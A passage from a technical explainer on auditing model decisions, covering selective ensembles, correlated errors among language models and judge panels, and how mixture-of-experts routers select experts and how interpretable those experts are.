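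This guarantees that, for any given case, the ensemble has at most a 5 per cent chance of outputting a label other than the one most retrained models would give. In the experiments, no two ensembles of ten or more members gave different answers to the same test case, although one could abstain where another answered. These ensembles abstained on 1 to 5 per cent of cases in most data sets. On German Credit, an ensemble of ten members with different seeds abstained on 29 per cent of cases, and one with 20 members abstained on 17 per cent.

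The German Credit results also suggest that disagreement between members is a useful warning. An ordinary vote of ten members classified 74.6 per cent of applicants correctly. The selective ensemble classified 57.6 per cent correctly and abstained on 29.1 per cent. The ordinary vote was therefore right in about 81 per cent of the cases that the selective ensemble answered, but in only about 58 per cent of those on which it abstained. The selective ensemble still misclassified about 13 per cent of all applicants, because most retrained models can agree on a wrong label.

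### Consistent explanations

Retraining changes explanations as well as decisions. Black and colleagues computed feature attributions from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each feature changes. They then compared lists of the five most important features for applicants in the German Credit data set. Two retrained networks' lists for the same applicant had only 1.35 features in common on average, compared with 1.0 for one network's lists for two different applicants. A refused applicant could therefore get mostly different reasons after a routine retraining. The problem was much smaller on a data set about adults' incomes, where retrained networks shared about four of the five features.

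Averaging the members' attributions roughly doubled the agreement on key measures. Leaving out the unstable cases increased it further where abstention was common. This helps a bank that doesn't want its stated reasons to change with the random seed.

But a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose that in every retrained ensemble, income's attribution is +0.4 in half the members and −0.4 in the other half. The average is always 0, even though every member relies heavily on income. That average would be correct if the ensemble averaged its members' scores, but a selective ensemble outputs the result of a vote, and a vote can't be explained by averaging the members' attributions.

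Black and colleagues prove a further problem with gradients: two models can give everyone the same labels and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. For example, one model's score might rise steadily with income and cross the approval threshold at 40,000. Another's might be about 10 above that income and about −10 below it, with small variations that depend only on debt. Both models approve the same people, but the second model's gradients attribute its score entirely to debt except very close to the threshold. If every member worked like the second model, the explanations could be perfectly consistent and still lead a refused applicant to reduce a debt that had no effect on the decision. Even a consistent and faithful explanation may be useless to an applicant if the main reason is something they can't change, such as age.

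### When the members make the same mistake

Suppose three members are each wrong about 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent of cases and all three in 0.1 per cent, so the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent. If their errors coincide, the majority is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, as often as a single member. The vote is also always unanimous, so there is no disagreement to serve as a warning.

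Language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

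A formula from survey sampling converts such correlations into an effective number of independent members. For $n$ members whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 answers carry as much information as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers could not raise this above 1.7.

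### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and combine several of these judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. The table gives correlations from two studies, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
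|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. When at least one judge disagreed, the panel's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 63.1 per cent.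 Disagreement was therefore a good reason to check an answer, though agreement was much weaker evidence that an answer was right than it appeared. Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error, so some errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

The three frontier judges in the table had an average accuracy of 92 per cent on 400 pairs of answers. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong in about 1.8 per cent of cases, but it was wrong in 6.7 per cent. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, because frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with each other. The small open models made different mistakes from the frontier models, so the mixed panel provided the most independent evidence. However, its majority was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared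 with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges, so the panel that gives the best warnings may not give the most accurate verdicts.

Shared errors also distort the conclusions people draw from panels. In up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the test counted each judge's vote as separate evidence. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct.

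A low correlation does not prove that a panel is safe. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges with the same bias failing together, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel seemed more independent, but 21 per cent of its most strongly supported decisions were wrong.

### Keeping the separate outputs

All these checks need the members' separate outputs. If the bank stores only the average for each of the first two applicants in the entropy table, both records show 0.5, and nobody can later tell which applicant the members disagreed about. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) formally describes how the disagreement becomes part of an ensemble's overall entropy once people treat the ensemble as a single model. Storing only the outcome of a vote causes the same problem, since "refused" could mean 10 votes to 0 or 6 to 4.

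Comparing several combined scores does not recover the lost information. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that the disagreement between ensembles vanishes as each ensemble grows. Suppose two companies each average 1,000 networks, and in each ensemble half the networks give an applicant 0.9 and half give 0.1. Both companies sell the bank a score of 0.5, so the bank sees two matching scores even though the networks behind each one are evenly split.

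## How a mixture-of-experts router chooses

A bank that saves each ensemble member's score can check later where the members disagreed. The experts in a mixture-of-experts network don't output decisions of their own, so the bank has no separate scores to save, but it can record which experts the router selected for each token in each layer. How much this record helps explain a decision depends on what the router responds to.

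### Scores, weights and outputs

When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the network represents it as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which reflects both the token and the text before it. The router has a separate set of weights for each expert. It multiplies the hidden state by these weights and adds up the results, which gives each expert a score. In matrix form, the scores for a hidden state $h$ are $g = Ph$, where $P$ has one row per expert. The layer then selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the set $S$, and combines their outputs $f_i(h)$:

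$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(g_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(h)$$

The formula for the weights $w_i$ is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. A softmax over all four gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer drops the last two experts and rescales the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The details vary between models. For example, the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replace the softmax with another function.

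The expert with weight 0.73 may have less influence than the other expert. If its output has length 1 and the other's has length 5, they add vectors of length 0.73 and 1.35 to the network's running total, so the expert with the smaller weight changes the total almost twice as much. Later layers may also use one expert's contribution more than the other's. A routing log therefore records which experts were selected, and perhaps their weights, but not how much each one influenced the result.

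The selection is also all or nothing. In the example, the expert with score 0 would still contribute nothing if its score rose to 0.99. At 1.01, it would replace the expert with score 1, and the layer's output could change abruptly.

### Balancing the load

Training tends to favour a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more. The neglected experts waste memory, and because large models spread their experts over many processors, the processor running a popular expert can delay the others. So developers usually push the router to use all the experts about equally.

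One way is to add a penalty for uneven use. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, use a penalty that simplifies to

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \Bigl(\bar p_i - \frac{1}{E}\Bigr)^2$$

where $E$ is the number of experts and $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over a batch of inputs. With four experts, averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.27, and equal averages give 0. If a batch contains only loan applications, this pushes the router to spread them over all the experts, even if one expert would suit them all. The penalty is also the same whether the router separates legal terms from numbers or divides the tokens arbitrarily.

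Balancing helps performance enough to be worth this drawback to developers. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) compared language models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better. A dense network scored 24.90. Adding a layer of 64 experts lowered the score only to 24.80 without balancing, but to 23.65 with it.

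Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove for a simplified case that such a penalty stops whatever the tokens in a batch have in common from affecting the router's choices. If the shared part of their hidden states raised expert 1's score by 3 for every token, expert 1 would receive too many tokens. The penalty disappears only if the shared part raises all the experts' scores by the same amount, which leaves the selection unchanged. In a batch of loan applications, the shared subject of loans might therefore have little effect on the routes.

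The router in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, showed signs of this by suppressing the main direction that hidden states shared. Two models trained without a balancing penalty did not show these signs, but they also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The models without a penalty balance the use of their experts by adding a correction to each expert's score during selection. Training raises the correction for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones, so an expert can be selected partly because it was underused during training. *DeepSeek-V4* combines this method with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text.

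Training also never checks whether a different route would have been better. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, note that the main training objective scores only the route the network took, and load balancing depends only on overall statistics. They found that the routers in four models did well on tokens the model predicted confidently. On uncertain tokens, which matter most in hard reasoning, the routers consistently missed better routes that needed no more computation. Retraining only the last layer's router was enough to change two models' results on mathematics competitions. A log of which experts processed a token is therefore not evidence that they were the best ones for it.

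### Routing by a fixed table

Roller and colleagues also tested whether routing has to be meaningful. They used a method called hash routing, in which they randomly assigned each token in the model's vocabulary to one of 64 experts before training and never changed the assignment. "Income" might always go to expert 12, for instance, and "debt" to expert 40. The table gives the perplexity of models trained on Reddit discussions.

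| How the layer selects an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense network) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Fixed random table | 23.22 |
| Fixed table that balances the load | 23.16 |
| Similar tokens go to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Similar tokens go to different experts | 23.17 |
| The previous token determines the expert | 24.16 |
| The position in the text determines the expert | 25.07 |

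The random table beat the learned router, and grouping similar tokens made the results worse. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens are the hardest to tell apart, so it helps to give them different experts. But the choice of expert must still depend on the text, since routing by position was no better than having no experts. A random table works because it always sends a given token, such as "income", to the same expert, which can learn to process it.

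However, the learned router did slightly better in a network with five expert layers of 16 experts each, and also on a data set with a vocabulary of 267,739 tokens. In 62 small experiments, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that five variants of one learned method were practically equivalent, while fixed tables and some other simple schemes raised perplexity by 1.1 to 2.2. *Self-Routing* (2026) found that random routing was substantially worse than learned routing. It also found that using part of the hidden state directly as the experts' scores, with no router weights to train, worked about as well as a learned router, even when that part was chosen at random.

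These experiments show that a network can make good use of experts without dividing its input in a way people would recognise, but not that learned routers divide it arbitrarily. Hash routing is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using it in the first several layers, where a routing log contains no information that isn't already in the text.

### Similar hidden states, similar experts

For learned routers, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the scores are weighted sums. Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must therefore get nearly the same scores:

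$$\lVert Ph_1 - Ph_2 \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

Here $\lVert P \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can magnify a difference. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound and confirms the pattern in five models. It argues that experts seem to specialise because the network gives similar inputs similar hidden states, and that the router adds little.

Hidden states that get the same router scores can still be far apart. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the router reads only the first. The states (3, 0) and (3, 100) then get identical scores. Real routers also ignore most of the hidden state. If it has 2,048 numbers and there are 64 experts, at most 63 independent directions can affect which experts the router picks. Two loan applications could take the same route and still differ in ways that matter to the decision.

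Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that processed most of each solution. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight experts that share six, for example, overlap by 6/10, or 60 per cent. The sets overlapped by about 60 per cent for solutions to the same problem by different models, no more than for solutions to different problems by the same model. They overlapped much more for repeated solutions to one problem by one model. The routes therefore depended on which model wrote a solution about as much as on which problem it solved.

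The experts a router chooses for a prompt are also a poor guide to the ones it chooses while the model generates its answer. One test on a model called Ling-mini compared pairs of requests, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. The prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts. During the answers, some pairs kept using similar experts and others diverged sharply, and the routing on the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

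The effect was stronger in gpt-oss-20b. In its deeper layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts alone, but it rose substantially when the text included answers. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers are preparing the opening of the answer, which is similar for every request. An auditor who recorded routing only while the model read the applications could conclude that most of those experts were unnecessary.

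The router's confidence, the highest probability it gives any expert, may help warn of unusual input. It was lower on text with the words shuffled or reversed than on the original. But the test used only 16 passages, and scrambled text is much easier to detect than an unusual but well-written loan application.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine groups, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each group, they averaged each expert's routing weight in every layer of three models and listed the experts with the highest averages. They then measured how much these lists overlapped between groups.

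They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The last column of the table gives what the coefficient would be if every recorded token used the same experts in equal shares. For 8 experts out of 64, this is 1 − 8/64 = 0.875.

| Model | Experts selected | Overlap between groups | Gini coefficient | Gini if the selection never changed |
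|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The measured coefficients are slightly above the last column, as expected if nearly all the recorded tokens used the same experts with somewhat unequal weights. The comparison also gives a simpler explanation for Qwen3's higher coefficient, which is that eight experts are a smaller share of 128 than of 64. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead interpret the higher coefficient as a sign that larger pools of experts are more centralised.

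The main difficulty is that, unless they state otherwise, they used the routing weights at only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If a layer used a fixed table like those in the hash-routing experiments, "enzyme" and "plaintiff" could go to completely different experts, but the final token would always go to the same ones. The overlap between subjects would then be 1, and the Gini coefficient would equal the value in the last column. In a learned router's deeper layers, the hidden state at the final token may mostly reflect the coming answer, which is one of four letters in every subject. The method could therefore find a committee whether or not experts specialise by subject.

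Wang, Xu and colleagues also checked ordinary web text in ten languages, although only with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They found small committees there too, which received between 12 and 66 per cent of the routing weight in the listed layers. This is evidence that concentrated routing is not just a product of multiple-choice questions. In the 14 layers with published lists for both data sets, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 of them are also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts do seem to be used across different kinds of text, but most of the committee members changed.

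Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the committee matters by blocking its members in one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model gave no answer to over a third of the questions. The model therefore needs those experts for that test, but blocking any experts with so much of the weight might do similar damage. They acknowledge that they did not compare the results with blocking random or equally active experts.

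### Routing by domain, language and context

Experts outside the committee may still specialise. In the paper's examples, the router sent words such as "the" and "which" to committee members across many subjects, but sent chemical symbols and financial jargon to various experts depending on context.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found clearer differences when they counted experts over whole passages, comparing 100 passages of general web text with 100 of mathematics. Two passages from different collections had less similar hidden states than two from the same collection, and passages with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar experts. Context also affected routing. In gpt-oss-20b's first layer, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

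Studies have also used routing patterns to find language-specific experts and to improve performance in languages with little training data. Security researchers have found that expert selections can leak information about users' queries. The routes therefore contain a good deal of information about the text, even when people can't describe what a particular expert does.

Nikolic and colleagues compared learned routing with human categories, though in a small model that reconstructs sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The learned assignments correlated at 0.80 with the five categories, but the model had a lower loss (15.7) than one that had to route by category (16.6). Some of this gain may come from having seven experts instead of five. Still, the learned groups sometimes cut across categories or split them, which suggests that a category label can roughly describe an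 expert even if the router doesn't use that category to choose.

These findings are compatible with a high overlap at the last token, because routing can differ between mathematics and general web text and still be nearly the same at the end of every exam question. The findings support the broad claim that two kinds of text tend to use different experts better than they support a specific claim that a refused application went to "the credit experts".

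### Routes across layers

Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 5 in the next. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, nevertheless found a common pattern across layers. In each layer of four models, they kept only the part of the hidden state that can affect which experts the router selects. They then rotated these parts to make each token's position as similar as possible across layers, and looked for one linear rule that predicts a token's position in the next layer from its current one.

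A single rule explained 3 to 22 per cent of the variation without the rotation and 39 to 71 per cent with it. The higher figures were 79 to 90 per cent of what separate rules for each pair of layers could explain. A token's routes in different layers are therefore related, so 20 layers that route two applications alike provide fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence that the network treats them alike.

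The shared pattern is too coarse to replace a log of which experts the router selected. In OLMoE, predictions using all 63 relevant directions recovered about 70 per cent of the selected experts. Using only the two most important directions made the positions easier to predict but recovered 32 per cent of the experts. Labzin and colleagues also found that sharing router weights between layers badly damaged the models.

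### Why the same text can take different routes

The routing formula always gives the same result for the same numbers, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Serving software may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware, the program version, or the number of other requests in the same batch.

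Most rounding differences don't change which experts are selected. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every expert's score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. If the router selects the top two of four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the gap is 1, so changes below 0.5 don't affect the selection. If the third score were 0.999 instead of 0, changes of 0.0005 could be enough to swap the second and third experts.

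Such near-ties are common. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in a program for serving models, then ran the same text through the same model in a program for training them. About 10 per cent of the router decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Token probabilities changed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in a comparable dense model. Ma and colleagues explain how changing the batch size could have a similar effect, but they do not measure how often it does.

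Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, shows that a rounding difference can change the text a model writes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds up the outputs of six experts for each token, and there are 720 possible orders for adding them. Zhu changed only this order, in one layer and for one token, while rounding the running sum more coarsely than the software normally does. The 720 orders produced 10 different continuations of the prompt "why the sheep". For a Chinese prompt meaning "a friend called yesterday", Zhu also rounded the experts' outputs before adding them, which left 360 distinct orders. The text went on to describe layoffs at the friend's company in 202 of them and hiring in 113.

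Zhu stresses that these experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in normal use. With the software's usual rounding, none of the orders tested changed the routes or the text. In a wider test, Zhu picked the order that changed the numbers most, and the text differed within 32 tokens for 36 of 50 prompts.

Suppose an auditor wants to know which experts processed a refused application. The application has 500 tokens and the network has 50 mixture-of-experts layers, so running the text again on other software would produce 25,000 router decisions, one for each token at each layer. If the rate that Ma and colleagues measured applied, about 2,500 of them would differ from the originals, and the auditor could examine experts that had no part in the refusal.

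Developers can reduce this problem by fixing the order of addition. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that gives bit-for-bit the same result for a token wherever it appears in a batch, with little loss of speed. This only helps an auditor who can use the same software and model version. Developers can also save the selected experts at the time of the decision and force the network to reuse them. Ma and colleagues developed one such method, called rollout routing replay, to make training more stable. It halved the average difference between the two programs' output probabilities, to nearly the level of the dense model. Some difference remains because the second program still calculates the experts' weights and outputs itself.

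*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes this method and another form of routing replay, which reuses routes calculated by the training software. An audit would need the routes from the system that made the decision, since the training software's routes may differ.

A replay that produces the same text may not have used the same experts. In one of Zhu's runs, rounding differences moved a router's scores by up to 0.014. The sixth and seventh experts' scores were only 0.003 apart, and a different expert took the last place in the fourth layer. The first four words of the output stayed the same, and the fifth changed from "fold" to "pen".

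## What individual experts do

A log of the experts that processed a refused loan application helps an auditor only if someone knows what those experts do. Herbst and colleagues argue that one sentence, such as "this expert completes legal citations", is usually enough to describe an expert. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a typical expert handles several unrelated things, so an accurate description needs a paragraph. On OLMoE, a small open model, most of Herbst and colleagues' labels scored above 0.8 out of 1 in their own test. Labels from the same method averaged 0.31 in Lasy and colleagues' test.

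### Looking for single neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with neurons, using k-sparse probing to measure how many it takes to recognise a concept. For example, to test for the concept "this token is a number", the researchers collect tokens that are numbers and tokens that are not, and find the $k$ neurons whose average outputs differ most between the two groups. They then train a simple classifier on the outputs of only those $k$ neurons. If the classifier works with one neuron, the network may have a neuron dedicated to numbers. If it needs 32, the concept is spread over many neurons.

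They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code, and parts of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Six of their 12 models were dense and six were mixtures of experts. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of detections that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the probe detects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

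Probes on experts scored higher than probes on dense layers in nearly every comparison. The gap was largest when probes used a single neuron, where those on experts often scored close to 1. Scores were also higher for mixture-of-experts models that select a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128, scored higher than Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, though Mixtral still scored higher than its dense counterparts. These results fit the argument that routing reduces superposition.

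### The best of a thousand experts

However, the comparison favours mixtures. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of a mixture, then reported the best probe's score for each model. The dense model, OLMo-1B, has only 16 layers, while OLMoE has 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts, so OLMoE's best score is more likely to be high by chance.

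The experts' scores are also noisier than the dense layers' scores. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept and tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. With even routing, an OLMoE expert would get 625 of these, with 156 in the test set. A dense layer's test set has 1,250. Suppose every probe in both models would classify 80 per cent of new tokens correctly. The sampling error would be about 1.1 percentage points for a dense layer and 3.2 for an expert. If these errors were independent, the best of 16 layers would score about 82 per cent and the best of 1,024 experts about 90 per cent. Choosing the best layer or expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this effect, but the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

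The router's filter can also make a concept easy to detect. The 5,000 tokens are half positive and half negative before the filter, but the paper describes no rebalancing afterwards. If 95 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert are numbers, a probe that always predicts "number" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron, and a search for the best expert would tend to find such cases. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting. They reasonably wanted to measure each expert on the tokens it processes, but the dense layers' tokens were not sorted in this way.

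Their controls are for size. They matched most models by the number of parameters used per token. They also compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token, and OLMoE still did much better. This is good evidence that the advantage does not come from parameter count alone. But OLMo-7B has only 32 layers to search and no router, and the paper reports no control for either difference. The same problem affects the trend with sparser routing:

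| Model | Experts selected | Experts to search | Tokens per expert, if routing is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 313 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 625 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 768 | 625 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 256 | 1,250 |

The models with the sparsest routing have the most experts to choose from and the smallest test sets, both of which raise the best score. Expert neurons may well be cleaner than dense ones, but these results probably overstate the difference.

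Even a neuron that detects a concept perfectly can respond only to the tokens that reach its expert. If an expert processes a tenth of the numbers in a text, a neuron in it that detects numbers cannot respond to the other nine tenths.

### Labels written by a language model

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts, covering all those in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5. For each expert, they ranked about 62,500 snippets of 32 tokens each by the length of the expert's largest weighted output, which measures how much the expert changed the network's running total. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received 20 of the expert's top 40 snippets and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. It then received the label, 10 more of the expert's top snippets and 10 from other experts in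 the layer, and judged which snippets fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes terms from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in particular tokens.

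Other labels are less useful. In ERNIE's layer 4, one expert has the label "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and another has "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". An auditor could hardly tell these two experts apart by their labels.

A label also depends heavily on which snippets the language model reads. One ERNIE expert responded to statements that explain something or stress its importance. In 12 of the 20 snippets, the subject was a word like "this" or "that", so the label required such a word. The scorer then rejected nine of the ten genuine examples, giving an F1 of 0.18.

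The high scores come from each expert's 40 strongest snippets, fewer than one in a thousand of those collected. An OLMoE expert processes about one token in eight, so the test covers very little of what it normally processes.

### The trigger-and-target test

To check whether the labels describe what experts contribute to the output, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. For example, in "the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They used 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts and ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct effect on the target's score, excluding effects through later layers.

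In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. OLMoE selects eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all ranks in the top eight. Only a first-place ranking is much evidence of how large the expert's contribution was.

The labels do predict something about routing. The router consistently selected the labelled expert for sentences written for that expert, but left it out for 80 per cent of sentences written for other experts. Routing spread evenly across the experts would leave it out in 87.5 per cent of cases, so the 80 per cent figure is useful only in contrast with the result for the expert's own sentences.

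But the test can show only that an expert is active on text about role-playing games, not what else the expert does. An auditor with a routing log knows that the expert was active and wants to infer what kind of text the model was processing, which requires knowing what else activates that expert.

### Related topics or unrelated ones

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, they are mostly unrelated, such as diseases and electronic components.

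They give two arguments for the superposed hypothesis. The first is that unrelated topics interfere less with each other within an expert. A text about bruises rarely mentions diodes, so an expert that handles both will rarely have to process them together. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, so they would interfere with each other if one expert handled both.

The other argument is that load balancing gives every expert a mix of subjects. The balancing penalty spreads each training batch over all the experts, so if one batch is mostly medical text and a later one is mostly legal text, every expert is trained on some of both. This depends on each batch covering few subjects. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, enough for thousands of documents, so the argument seems weak for that model unless its developers balanced smaller groups of text separately. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick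 cite an experiment in which balancing over small groups made a model use the same experts for every topic.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. A language model described every feature, and a program sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were assigned at random to clusters of equal size, they would fall into about

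$$50\,\Bigl(1 - \bigl(\tfrac{49}{50}\bigr)^{20}\Bigr) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in the deepest layer they tested in each model.

These results are strong evidence that experts don't each specialize in one narrow topic, but weaker evidence that they don't specialize in a broad domain. With 50 clusters, a domain like medicine could easily be split into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance, bringing it closer to 11. Finally, Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to only one expert. If two experts both relied on a general medical feature, it would be counted for only one of them, and the other's remaining features might look more scattered than they are.

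Sorting an expert's tokens by meaning could also miss that the expert performs the same task on all of them. For example, an expert that completes half-finished words would respond to fragments of drug names, brands and surnames, which might be sorted into three clusters. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what they mean or by the processing they need.

They also looked directly for experts that specialise in broad domains, using 10 million tokens from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal texts and computer code. For most experts in gpt-oss-20b, each collection's share of the expert's tokens was close to its share of all the text. For a few experts, one collection, such as code, was strongly overrepresented.

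### How RouterInterp writes an explanation

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on the superposed hypothesis, has three steps. It first looks for the features that get an expert selected. For expert $i$ with router score $g_i$, it calculates the margin

$$m_i = g_i - \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the score the expert has to beat to be among the $k$ selected. Suppose the expert scores 2.0 and has to beat 1.5, so its margin is 0.5. If removing a feature would lower the margin by 0.8, the expert would lose its place, so that feature helped to get it selected. The method estimates this effect for every feature and keeps 45 per expert, favouring those that help more on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens.

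For each feature, it then collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the router selected the expert and one where it didn't. Finally, a language model compares the sets and writes a single description, merging features that follow the same pattern.

The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b lists words for injuries and medical conditions, code and other structured writing, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Any short label that covered all of these would be too vague to be useful.

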